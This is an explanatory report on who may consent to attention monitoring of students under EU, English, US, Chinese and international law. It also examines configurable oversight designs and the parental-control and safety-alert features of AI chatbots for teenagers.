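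### When a signature is not free consent

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to all personal data, including a stored attention score. An organisation needs a legal basis for handling such data, and consent is only one of several. Schools can often rely on their public task of educating children, which requires no one's agreement. If a school relies on consent, the consent must be freely given, and a case from northern Sweden shows how hard this is to achieve.

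The school board in Skellefteå tested face recognition for taking attendance at an upper secondary school. *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the trial, which involved 22 students for about three weeks. The board said a teacher needed ten minutes to take the register for each class, and that automating this would save the school 17,280 hours a year. The school stored the data on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cabinet. Guardians had given explicit consent, and students could stay out of the trial.

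The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, anyway. Its *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019) explains that the consent was invalid because of the clear imbalance between the students and the school. Students depend on the board for their education, and taking attendance is a way for the school to control them, so their agreement could not count as voluntary. The regulator also found that a school can take attendance by less intrusive means, and that the board had not properly assessed the risks. A Swedish court upheld the fine in 2021, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

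This trial was about as careful as a school is likely to run, with few students, secure storage and the option to withdraw, yet the consent was still invalid. A school that wanted to monitor attention would have the same power over its pupils, so signed consent forms would be a weak defence. The regulator's point about less intrusive means would also apply, since a teacher can see who seems lost.

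Part of the decision is harder to apply to attention monitoring. Face recognition fell under the GDPR's strict rules for sensitive data because it identified the students. The Commission notes that the GDPR, unlike the AI Act, counts data as biometric only if they can confirm who somebody is. An attention score from a headband may therefore be ordinary personal data, unless it reveals something about the student's health, such as signs of ADHD.

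A Polish case ended differently. In 2020 the Polish regulator fined a primary school in Gdańsk for using fingerprint readers in its canteen. Parents had agreed to the readers, but children without a stored fingerprint had to wait at the end of the queue. A Warsaw court later overturned the fine. The two cases suggest that European courts and regulators have not settled how much pressure stops consent from being freely given, though having to wait for lunch is an unusually clear example of a penalty for refusing.

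If a school relies on its public task instead of consent, a student can object, and the school must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. This is much weaker than a veto, because the school is the first to judge whether its own reasons are compelling.

The GDPR sets an age at which children can consent for themselves only for online services that rely on consent. The default is 16, and countries may lower it to 13. A 14-year-old can therefore agree to such a learning app on her own in Sweden, which chose 13, but needs a parent's approval in Germany, which kept 16.

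### The pupil's veto in England

The AI Act's ban doesn't apply to schools in England, since Britain has left the EU. But pupils there have a right that few others have. The *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* created a student veto, a rule under which the student's refusal stops the monitoring even if the parents have agreed. It covers schools and colleges in England and Wales, and works as follows:

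1. The school must tell the parents of any pupil under 18 that it plans to process her biometric information.
2. At least one parent must consent in writing.
3. If the other parent objects in writing, the school may not go ahead.
4. If the pupil refuses or objects at any time, the school must stop, whatever her parents have signed.
5. The school must offer a reasonable alternative, such as a card instead of a fingerprint, so that refusing costs her nothing.

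*Facial recognition technology in schools*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, links pupils' veto to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The veto has no minimum age, so a seven-year-old who won't put her finger on the reader has the same power to refuse as a 17-year-old. But even a 17-year-old can't agree to the system without a parent's consent.

The Act's official explanatory notes, *Protection of biometric information of children in schools etc*, state that the consent rule applies only if the school will use the information in an automated biometric recognition system, meaning one that establishes or checks who somebody is. The rule would therefore not cover a headband that scores concentration, or a webcam program that estimates gaze without matching the face to a name.

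Suppose a school laptop uses its webcam to log a pupil in by face recognition and then to estimate her attention. Under the 2012 Act, she could veto the login, which takes a second and reveals only her identity, but not the attention scoring, which lasts the whole lesson and is supposed to reveal what her mind is doing. Parliament could extend the Act to cover software that infers a pupil's mental state. It probably didn't leave such software out deliberately, since the debate in 2012 was about fingerprints and canteens.

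Outside the Act, English pupils depend on the UK GDPR. Privacy International's *From Playground to Database* describes one kind of monitoring it covers, in which school software logs how long a pupil takes to answer a question and compares her with other users across the country. A school can usually justify such logs by its public task, and the pupil can object but cannot insist that the school stop.

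In July 2024 the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, whose pupils are aged 11 to 18. The school had introduced face recognition for canteen payments in March 2023 without first assessing the risks, and had sent parents a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part. The regulator held that failing to return a slip is not consent. It added that most of the pupils were old enough to consent for themselves under data protection law, so relying on parents to opt out had deprived the pupils of their own rights.

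That remark draws on Gillick competence, a concept in English law. In 1985 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that a doctor could give contraceptive advice to a girl under 16 without telling her parents, if she understood enough to decide for herself. Lord Scarman explained that a parent's right to decide gives way when the child reaches that level of understanding. There is no fixed age, and a child may be competent to make one decision but not another. Under this approach, a 14-year-old could exercise her own data rights if she understands what the software infers, who sees the result, and how long the school keeps it.

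Gillick competence is weaker protection for a child who wants to refuse. In 1992 the Court of Appeal overrode a 16-year-old girl with anorexia who refused to move to a specialist treatment unit, although the law generally allowed someone her age to consent to treatment. A pupil refusing a headband is in a very different position because her life is not at risk, but the case shows that a right to consent does not automatically include a right to refuse. The explicit veto in the 2012 Act is valuable for that reason.

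### The United States

American law has no general rule on monitoring students. Who must consent depends on whether the school is public, how old the student is and which state the student lives in.

The main federal law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, which applies to schools that receive federal education money. Parents may see their child's education records and ask the school to correct them. The school also needs their written consent to disclose records, with many exceptions. These rights pass to the student as soon as she turns 18 or enrols at a university, though a university may still show the records to parents who claim her as a dependant for tax purposes.

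FERPA gives no one a right to refuse monitoring, because it governs what happens to records and doesn't require consent to create them. If a school stores an attention score under a student's name, her parents can ask to see it, but if the software shows her a prompt and saves nothing, there is no record to request. A school can also treat a software company as a "school official" and send it recordings without asking the parents, as long as the company does work the school would otherwise do itself and the school controls how the company uses the data. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that families can't sue to enforce FERPA.

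The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) of 1978 comes closer to covering cognitive state. A school needs a parent's written consent before it requires a minor to submit to a federally funded survey, analysis or evaluation that reveals certain sensitive matters, including "mental or psychological problems". Congress had questionnaires and psychological tests in mind. A lapse of attention is not a psychological problem, so the law probably doesn't cover an ordinary attention score. It would be much more likely to apply to a headband trial that used a federal education grant to sort pupils by signs of ADHD or depression.

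The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects only children under 13. It requires companies that run online services for children to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. Under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a school can give this consent on the parents' behalf, as happens with many classroom products, if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes.

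The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and most companies had until April 2026 to comply. The amended rule covers biometric identifiers such as faceprints and voiceprints, requires separate consent for many disclosures to third parties, and forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. The FTC had also proposed to cover data *derived* from a child's face, voice or gait, which describes an attention score well, but it dropped that wording from the final rule. The amendment is therefore again mostly about recognising people. Video of a child was already personal information, so a company still needs consent to film an 11-year-old.

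Some states have passed laws on neural data, and their definitions leave similar gaps. In 2024 California added neural data to the sensitive information that its consumer privacy law protects, but excluded anything "inferred from nonneural information". The law therefore covers a BrainCo-style headband but not a webcam used to judge the same child's attention. Colorado's law, also passed in 2024, covers neural data only when somebody uses them, or intends to use them, for identification, which an attention headband doesn't need to do. Both laws mainly regulate companies, so they offer students little protection against a public school.

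State laws aimed at schools help more. Illinois school districts need written permission from a parent, or from the student once they turn 18, before collecting biometric information, and they may not deny services to a student because of a refusal. The definition of biometric information again depends on whether it is used for identification. A 2024 Ohio law restricts how schools and their technology providers monitor the cameras, microphones, keystrokes and browsing on school-issued devices. It allows exceptions, including teaching and exam proctoring, if the school gives notice beforehand. A school could describe most attention monitoring as teaching, so Ohio families may be notified of it without being asked for consent.

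The Constitution also protects students against public institutions. In 1985, the Supreme Court ruled on a school official's search of a 14-year-old's handbag and held that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies in public schools. It rejected the theory that school officials simply exercise the parents' authority, which was Blackstone's view of the schoolmaster. But it held that a school needs no warrant and only has to act reasonably, which gives schools wide discretion to search.

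Ogletree, who challenged Cleveland State University's room scan, was an adult student taking a chemistry exam at home. The university required him to show his bedroom to the webcam before the test. In August 2022 a federal judge held that this was an unreasonable search, partly because the university had other ways to deter cheating. The judge later ordered the university not to scan Ogletree's room unless it offered him a reasonable alternative or obtained his express consent. The order protected only Ogletree, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. The ruling also relied on the special status of the home, so it gives much less support to a student who objects to monitoring in a lecture hall.

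Parents have their own constitutional right to direct their children's upbringing. The Supreme Court recognized this right in the 1920s, when it struck down a law against teaching young children in foreign languages and another that would have forced nearly all children into public schools. The right limits only the government, so it doesn't apply to monitoring by a private school. Courts also generally don't read it as a right to control how a public school operates. In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected claims from parents in Palmdale, California, whose children, aged roughly 7 to 10, had answered a school survey that included questions about sex.

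The Supreme Court strengthened parents' position against schools in 2025, when it ruled for religious parents who wanted to take their children out of lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. That decision rested on religious freedom, so a parent who objects to an attention camera on privacy grounds can't easily use it. The doctrine also doesn't help a child who disagrees with her parents, since the right belongs to them.

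### China's line at 14

Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, in effect since November 2021, a company or institution that relies on consent must get it from a parent or guardian if the child is under 14. Students aged 14 and over generally give consent themselves.

The law treats all personal information about a child under 14 as sensitive, so a younger pupil's attention score is sensitive whether or not it is biometric. On paper, this covers attention monitoring of younger pupils better than the American or English rules do. An older student's score is sensitive only if it fits the general definition, for example because a leak could easily harm the student's dignity.

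A provider may not withhold a service because someone refuses consent, unless the service needs the data to work. That should limit what people lose by refusing. But public bodies can process information without consent when they need it to carry out their legal duties, and a state school could try to argue that attention monitoring qualifies.

The law was not yet in force when the primary school pupils wore BrainCo headbands, but education officials protected them by ordering the school to stop. At Nanjing University, some students complained that nobody had asked for their consent. They are adults, so that consent would have been theirs to give rather than their parents'.

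### Children's rights in international law

Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, requires states to respect parents' responsibility to guide a child in a way that fits her evolving capacities. Under Article 12, children have a right to express their views on matters that affect them, and adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. Article 16 protects a child against arbitrary interference with her privacy.

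The Convention sets no age at which decisions pass from parent to child and gives the child no veto, so a court could still find good reasons to override a 16-year-old who objects to the webcam. Welsh Government's *Protection of biometric information in schools and colleges* tells schools to consider Articles 12 and 16 of the Convention alongside the 2012 Act. A school following that advice would ask pupils for their views on attention software even though the Act doesn't require it.

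The UN committee that oversees the Convention went further in its General Comment 25 of 2021, on children's rights in the digital environment. It said that digital monitoring of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or done without their knowledge, and that children should have a right to object to surveillance in education. It also said that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate and respect the child's evolving capacities. Continuous attention scoring of a whole class looks very much like the routine surveillance the committee opposes. However, a general comment is only an interpretation of the Convention, and a pupil usually can't enforce it in a national court.

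UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against using neurotechnology on children and young people for purposes other than treatment. This advice would apply to a headband meant to raise marks even if the parents and the pupil consented, so its effect is similar to that of the European ban. But governments have no legal duty to follow the recommendation.

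### The four answers compared

| Law | Who decides | Age at which that changes | Price of refusing | Does it cover attention data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | Nobody can authorise a school | None | Does not arise | Yes, on the Commission's reading, if the software infers attention from biometric data |
| GDPR in the EU and UK | Often the school, under its public task | 13 to 16, for online services that rely on consent | A penalty can make consent invalid | Yes, usually as ordinary personal data |
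| England and Wales, 2012 Act | One parent, unless the other parent or the pupil objects | 18 | None, because the school must offer an alternative | Only if the system also recognises the pupil |
| US, FERPA | The school decides on monitoring, and parents have rights over the records | 18, or on entering university | No right to refuse monitoring | Yes, once the school stores it in a pupil's record |
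| US, COPPA | A parent, or the school in the parent's place | 13 | The company may not demand more data than the activity needs | Video yes, but the FTC dropped wording on data derived from faces |
| China | A parent or guardian, where consent is the basis | 14 | The provider may not withhold the service unless it needs the data | Yes, as sensitive data for all children under 14 |
| UN Convention | Parents guide, and the child's views carry more weight as she matures | No fixed age before 18 | The UN committee wants a right to object | Yes, as a matter of privacy, but pupils can rarely enforce it |

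## How control can be divided by settings

Most of the laws compared above treat monitoring as one decision and give it to one party. In practice it involves many smaller decisions, and a family may agree on some but not others. A 14-year-old who wants the webcam off may not mind her parents knowing that she skipped two problems. Her parents may not care where she was looking as long as she finishes her homework. Configurable oversight is a design that turns these decisions into separate settings, so that different people can control different parts of the monitoring.

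### Nine settings

| Setting | Least intrusive choice | Most intrusive choice |
|---|---|---|
| What the software senses | Answers and time spent on each task | Face, voice, screen or brain signals, all the time |
| Where it processes the signal | On the student's own device | On the company's servers |
| What it infers | Whether she has finished the work | Her attention, emotions or risk of self-harm |
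| How long it keeps the result | Until the session ends | Indefinitely |
| Who sees the result | The student | Parents, teachers, managers and the vendor |
| In how much detail | "Finished 12 of 15 problems" | A score for every minute, with video |
| Whether the student sees it first | She sees it and can comment before anyone else does | Adults see it and she never does |
| Who may change a setting | The student, or student and parent together | The school or the company alone |
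| How she contests a flag | She can delete it or ask a person to review it | She can't |

Some choices make others unnecessary. If the laptop analyses the webcam video and never sends it anywhere, as with Delft's IntelliEye program, a family doesn't have to decide which adults may watch the footage. But the laptop can still send out the attention score, so processing on the device protects less than it seems to. The power to change settings matters more than any single choice, because whoever has it can undo the other choices.

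Existing products usually leave one or two settings open and fix the others. Alpha School lets parents decide when the camera records, but the school decides how long to keep the footage. If all nine settings were open, even two options each would allow 512 combinations, and few families would work through them. Most parents in the West Virginia text-message district had never logged in to the website with their child's grades.

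### Apps that share oversight within a family

Online safety researchers have built several apps that try to share control between parents and children. These apps deal with the same conflict over what a parent may see, though none measures attention.

Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues designed Circle of Trust as an alternative to ordinary parental control apps. According to *Teen Talk* (2024), parents see only the inappropriate messages their teenager exchanges, and can negotiate with the teenager about removing particular people from a trusted circle. In a 2020 study, 17 pairs of parents and children compared it with a conventional app. Both groups found Circle of Trust more useful and easier to use, and were more willing to adopt it. Families who valued privacy and trust liked it best, while those who valued transparency and control preferred the conventional app. Ghosh and colleagues concluded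 that Circle of Trust suited teenagers better than younger children.

The study measured families' opinions of the app, not whether it made anyone safer. The main idea would carry over to a study platform, which could notify a parent about an unusual evening without reporting every minute of ordinary ones. But a parent can't check a flag for inattention the way she can read and judge a flagged message.

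Equal oversight proved harder to achieve. In 2022 Mamtaj Akter and colleagues tested an app called CO-oPS with 19 pairs of parents and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Parent and teenager could each see the other's installed apps and the permissions those apps had, such as camera access. *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025) reports that parents were comfortable reviewing their teenagers' apps and giving feedback, but teenagers were reluctant to review their parents' apps. Some participants feared that the app would damage trust in the family.

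In the families studied in *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025), parents and teenagers had equal permissions to oversee each other but did not use them equally, presumably because parents could already take the teenagers' phones away. The teenagers probably didn't lack the skill, since they often gave the rest of the family technical help, but they felt that it was not their place to oversee their parents. A 14-year-old would probably gain more from a right to refuse monitoring than from a right to monitor her parents.

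Parents in the CO-oPS study already checked phones by hand or used control apps to block new installations. A teenager who gets the software switched off may therefore face more questions and inspections, which she may or may not prefer to the software.

The companies behind the apps also see family data. *Protection or punishment?* (2021) cites a study of 46 parental control apps, 72% of which shared data with third parties that their privacy policies didn't mention. A setting that controls only which relatives see the data doesn't restrict access by the vendor or the third parties it shares data with. The paper also cites research in which children mostly found such apps too restrictive, invasive and bad for their relationship with their parents.

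### Learner models that students can dispute

Tutoring software usually keeps a learner model, a running estimate of what a student knows. Open learner models let the student see that estimate. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) describes versions that a student can only inspect, versions she can negotiate over, and versions she can edit freely.

Mr Collins, one of the first negotiated models, offers a procedure for contesting a flag. As *Towards Mining Creative Thinking Patterns from Educational Data* (2022) describes it, the process runs roughly like this:

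1. The student compares the software's estimate of her knowledge with her own.
2. If she disagrees, she challenges it.
3. If the software's evidence still contradicts her, it gives her a question on the disputed topic.
4. The software updates the model with the outcome.

An attention flag can't be tested as cleanly, because no question can establish whether a student was paying attention at ten past seven. The software could instead ask about the material she had supposedly missed. A right answer wouldn't prove that she had been paying attention, since she might have known it already, but it would show that any lapse had done little harm, and the software could delete the flag. A wrong answer would at least point her to something worth reviewing.

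Letting students edit the record freely may go too far. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) mentions anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they could not change its assessment. A teacher would have even more reason to distrust a record that students could improve whenever they liked. So where a teacher relies on the data, it seems better to let students dispute it than edit it. If only the student sees the data, she can delete whatever she wants without misleading anyone.

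### Han and colleagues' five proposals

Han and colleagues drew five design proposals from their video experiment with adult students:

1. *Sense less.* Designers should prefer signs such as time on a task or answers to questions. Any camera sensing should run on the student's own device, where she can decline to install it, because opting out of a camera that covers a whole classroom is difficult.
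2. *Make hints optional.* A student should be able to ask for a hint, dismiss one, and choose how often they appear. The software should also explain why a hint has come up, for example because she has been on the same step for a while.
3. *Give students a say over teacher alerts.* The software should notify a teacher only at her request or with her prior agreement. Teachers could otherwise see trends for the whole class, and offer help by private message instead of walking over.
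4. *Ask for consent more than once.* Under "dynamic consent", the software asks at important moments, such as the start of a difficult task, whether to turn on sensing and whether to share the result with a teacher.
5. *Tell the student first.* The software offers her a tip in private, and then asks whether she would like her teacher to help.

The dismissible pause proposed for the ViBe platform would give students a similar choice at the moment of a flag.

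The students' answers most support the proposals about teachers. Students worried more about teachers and others learning of their emotional states than about a data breach. In written comments, 25 of the 132 mentioned embarrassment or judgement by other people. One student liked the private hint but thought it would be even better if the system asked before giving it.

Nobody has tested the five proposals together in a working product, and some could backfire. A consent request at the start of a hard task interrupts a student who is trying to concentrate, and people tend to click through frequent requests without reading them. A weekly choice with a visible off switch might work as well with fewer interruptions. Class-level trends hide individual students only if the class is large enough. In a remedial group of four, a teacher could easily guess who is confused.

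A child's consent in the moment also means less when a parent is standing behind her. Han and colleagues recommend further research with school pupils and in other cultures.

### What chatbots and AI tutors show adults

Chatbot companies have already had to choose many of these settings for teenagers. Character.AI lets users chat with AI versions of fictional characters. It introduced its reports to parents after at least two lawsuits in which parents blamed it for their children's self-harm or suicide, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025).

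| Product | What an adult sees | Can the adult read the conversation? | What the young person controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Alerts about serious safety concerns | No | Whether to link accounts, and when to unlink them |
| Character.AI | A weekly email on time spent and favourite characters | No | Whether to start sharing, and with which adults |
| Meta AI | Up to ten topics from the past seven days | No | Nothing in the list itself, but she sees the same topics |
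| Khanmigo | The chat history, and alerts about flagged messages | Yes | What she types |

With Character.AI's Parental Insights feature, the teenager enters the parent's email address and can invite several adults, according to the company's Safety Center, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. The weekly report lists the average daily time spent on the platform and the characters the teenager talks to most, but no chat logs (Waters, 2025, *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*). Since 25 November 2025, the company has barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

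Meta lets parents see the topics their teenager asked about, but not the questions or replies, and the teenager sees the same list (Meta, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*). In October 2026 the company extended parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app (MediaPost, *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, lets parents and teachers read a pupil's chats, and an adult gets an email when moderation software flags one. There is a reasonable case for this in a tutor, since the transcript shows a teacher where a pupil went wrong and pupils expect teachers to read their schoolwork. But a pupil who is ashamed of not understanding fractions may ask fewer questions if she knows her teacher will read them.

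ChatGPT's arrangement is the most detailed. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that either a parent or a teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts, which the other must accept. The parent can then set quiet hours, make new chats start in a study mode, or turn off features such as voice and image generation. The teenager can see these settings but not change them. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent gets a notice if the teenager does so. The link ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older.

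Parents generally don't learn what a teenager writes, but alerts are an exception. If software detects signs of self-harm, trained reviewers examine the case, and the parent may then get a short description of the type of concern, without the conversation. OpenAI accepted in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that some alarms would be false, but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent.

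The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that the system can also miss dangers. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the assessment produced two alerts across 450 prompts and that OpenAI disputed the findings. Two in 450 is not the share of dangers the system caught, because a conversation can contain many prompts and a parent needs only one alert.

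Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a separate test by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group. In October 2026 its researchers set up four linked pairs of parent and teenager accounts, one each for the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, and registered every teenager as 13. They used each pair to ask the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parent accounts had received nothing five days after testing ended. No parent account received anything about eating disorders.

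The researchers started a new conversation for every question, so their accounts may not have looked much like those of a real teenager in distress. The tests therefore can't show how often alerts fail in practice, but they do show that a parent who gets no alert can't conclude that their child is fine.

### One study platform at four ages

The example below uses an invented maths tutoring platform that logs answers and offers a webcam check of attention that is off by default. Nobody has tested this design, and it does not describe what any country's law requires. In the EU, the ban on emotion recognition would probably stop a school from using the webcam check, so there the example fits only families that choose the platform themselves.

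| | Aged 9 | Aged 13 | Aged 16 | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the raw webcam signal | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who sees the session summary | Child and parent together | The student first, then her parent in a weekly version with her comments | The student, who may share it | The student, who may share it |
| Who gets a safety alert | A trained member of staff, who then tells a parent | A trained member of staff, who tells her before telling a parent | A trained member of staff, who agrees with her which adult to tell unless the danger is immediate | A contact she has chosen, or the emergency services if her life is at risk |
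| Who can switch sensing off | Her parent at any time, or the child for the rest of a session | The student or her parent | The student | The student |
| What happens if parent and child disagree | The parent decides, for two weeks at a time | Sensing stays off while a teacher hears them both, and the teacher may then allow it for up to six weeks | The student's refusal stands | The parents have no say |

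The top row is the same at every age because nobody needs the video. The laptop analyses it and deletes it at once.

Suppose that one evening the webcam check flags each of the four students three times, although each was looking away to think. The laptop first shows the flags to the student alone. She can reply that she was working something out, and the platform then shows her a question about the problem on the screen. If she answers correctly, the platform deletes the flag. Suppose each student clears two of her three flags this way.

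That evening, the 9-year-old's parent sees that the child finished 12 of 15 problems and that one flag remains. The summary lists the problems first because the parent can check them but can't check the flag. The 13-year-old's parent sees a total at the end of the week, next to the child's comment that she looks out of the window when she thinks. The 16-year-old and the adult can each view, ignore or delete their own record.

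At 13, the teacher would apply the test for defensible paternalism before allowing the webcam. The parent of a 16-year-old can no longer impose the webcam but can still ask to see finished work, set a bedtime or refuse to pay for a phone. Some parents will think this limits their authority too early. Others could argue that it does so too late, since English law on biometric data gives even a seven-year-old a veto. The 9-year-old in the example can only pause the webcam, because her parents already make most decisions of this kind, but a stricter design could give her the final say too.

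The ages are approximate because children mature at different rates. Assessing each child's maturity would be fairer in theory, but it would require collecting more intimate information than the webcam does. A simpler rule would let a family move a child to the next column early by agreement, and require a review before anyone could move the child back.

### The power of defaults

Most people leave settings as they find them, so whoever chooses the default decides the outcome in most cases. In the trials of text messages to parents, for example, few households joined when researchers in West Virginia phoned to ask, but nearly all parents stayed in when the Washington trial enrolled them automatically and let them opt out.

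Companies know how much default settings matter. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI planned to enrol all young users automatically in the mode, which launched in August 2026. OpenAI has also changed a default that affects teenagers' data. According to an earlier help page, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the setting that lets the company use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models was off by default. The current page lists it as on, so a parent who links accounts now and never opens that menu has in effect agreed to this use.

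Defaults could depend on the kind of data. Messages about missed work could be on unless a family objects, because anyone can check them and they have helped pupils pass courses. Attention sensing could be off unless someone asks for it, and switch off again after a few weeks. Some students who might have benefited would go without it, but they would probably lose little, because the evidence that it improves learning is weak. A regulator or an elected school board would be better placed to set these defaults than a vendor, which gains from collecting more data, or a school, which may gain from having more to report.

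### Switching off without looking guilty

A student who turns monitoring off may seem to have something to hide. Whether that suspicion is fair depends largely on how many other students turn it off.

As an invented example, suppose 10 of 100 students want to avoid their work and all 10 switch the sensing off. If only 2 of the other 90 switch it off, 10 of the 12 students with it off are avoiding work, and a teacher who suspects one of them will usually be right. If 60 of the other 90 keep it off because they dislike cameras, only one in seven of the 70 students with it off is avoiding work. Making "off" the default leaves more students with it off for reasons other than avoiding work, so it protects students who refuse as well as those who never thought about it.

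The platform can also not report who has sensing on. ChatGPT, by contrast, notifies parents when a teenager unlinks her account. Without that notice, a teenager in danger could end the safety alerts without anyone knowing, but the notice also keeps teenagers from unlinking privately for ordinary reasons. Separate settings for attention sensing and safety alerts would solve much of this, because a student could turn off sensing in private and her parents would still hear if the alerts stopped.

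### Safety exceptions that widen

When ChatGPT's alerts to parents launched in September 2025, they covered only signs of self-harm. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI extended them in July 2026 to teenagers it had banned over violence. OpenAI then added possible signs of disordered eating. The current page also lists alerts for conversations that ChatGPT ends, and accounts that it temporarily suspends, over serious concerns about violence. These alerts are still rolling out and may follow a different review process from the self-harm alerts.

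Each new type of alert is easy to defend. Eating disorders can kill, and a parent would want to know if a company had banned her son over violence. Much of the outside pressure is also for more alerts, since campaign groups that tested ChatGPT criticised it for sending too few. A study platform could expand its alerts in the same way, from suicide to self-harm, then bullying, then "wellness", until a summary of a bad mood counts as a safety alert.

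Platforms could slow the widening of what triggers an alert by publishing a closed list of triggers, telling students before adding to it, and reporting each year how many alerts went out and how many were justified. They could also require a person to read every alert before it leaves the company. But a legislature can override any of these measures, as Tennessee did with its law on reporting threats in schools.

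### Homes where an alert is dangerous

Safety alerts usually rely on the parent to help, but some teenagers are distressed because of a parent. A message home could expose them to violence or reveal something they had good reason to hide. Even a bare list of topics could do this if it included sexuality or contraception.

Limiting the detail helps a little, and so does showing the teenager exactly what her parents will see, as Meta does. A better protection is to send the alert first to a trained person who can ask her whether home is safe, as in the four-age example. She could also name another adult in advance, such as an aunt or a grandparent. ChatGPT lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian at a time, while Character.AI allows several.

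Requiring a counsellor to review alerts first takes time, which matters when a student is suicidal. It would also require funding for counsellors at weekends, when many American schools leave alerts to the police. Settings also do little to stop a parent from forcing a child to hand over her password.

### When a school or company overrides the family

A school can make a family's choices pointless by requiring the product for coursework, and many American families already find it hard to opt out of text scanning. To prevent this, some settings have to be rights and not just options in the software. England's rule that schools must offer an alternative to biometric checks is one model. A school could also buy software without the intrusive functions, which would avoid disputes like the one at Nanjing University over who controls the switch.

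Companies can override families too, as the bankruptcy of Character.AI in October 2026 shows. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect users' data in the proposed sale. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports their claim that the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data also included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The states said the buyer would have had no duty to honour requests to delete the data.

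On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for the platform. Existing users' chat histories will move to the buyer, but under-18 accounts and their data will not, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. It is unclear from the announcement whether the buyer will receive chats that a 19-year-old user wrote at 16.

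A student's choices about who may see her data only work while the company honours them, and the company may be sold, go bankrupt or change its policy. Processing the data on her own device or deleting it early reduces this risk, because a buyer can't acquire recordings that the company never had or has already deleted.
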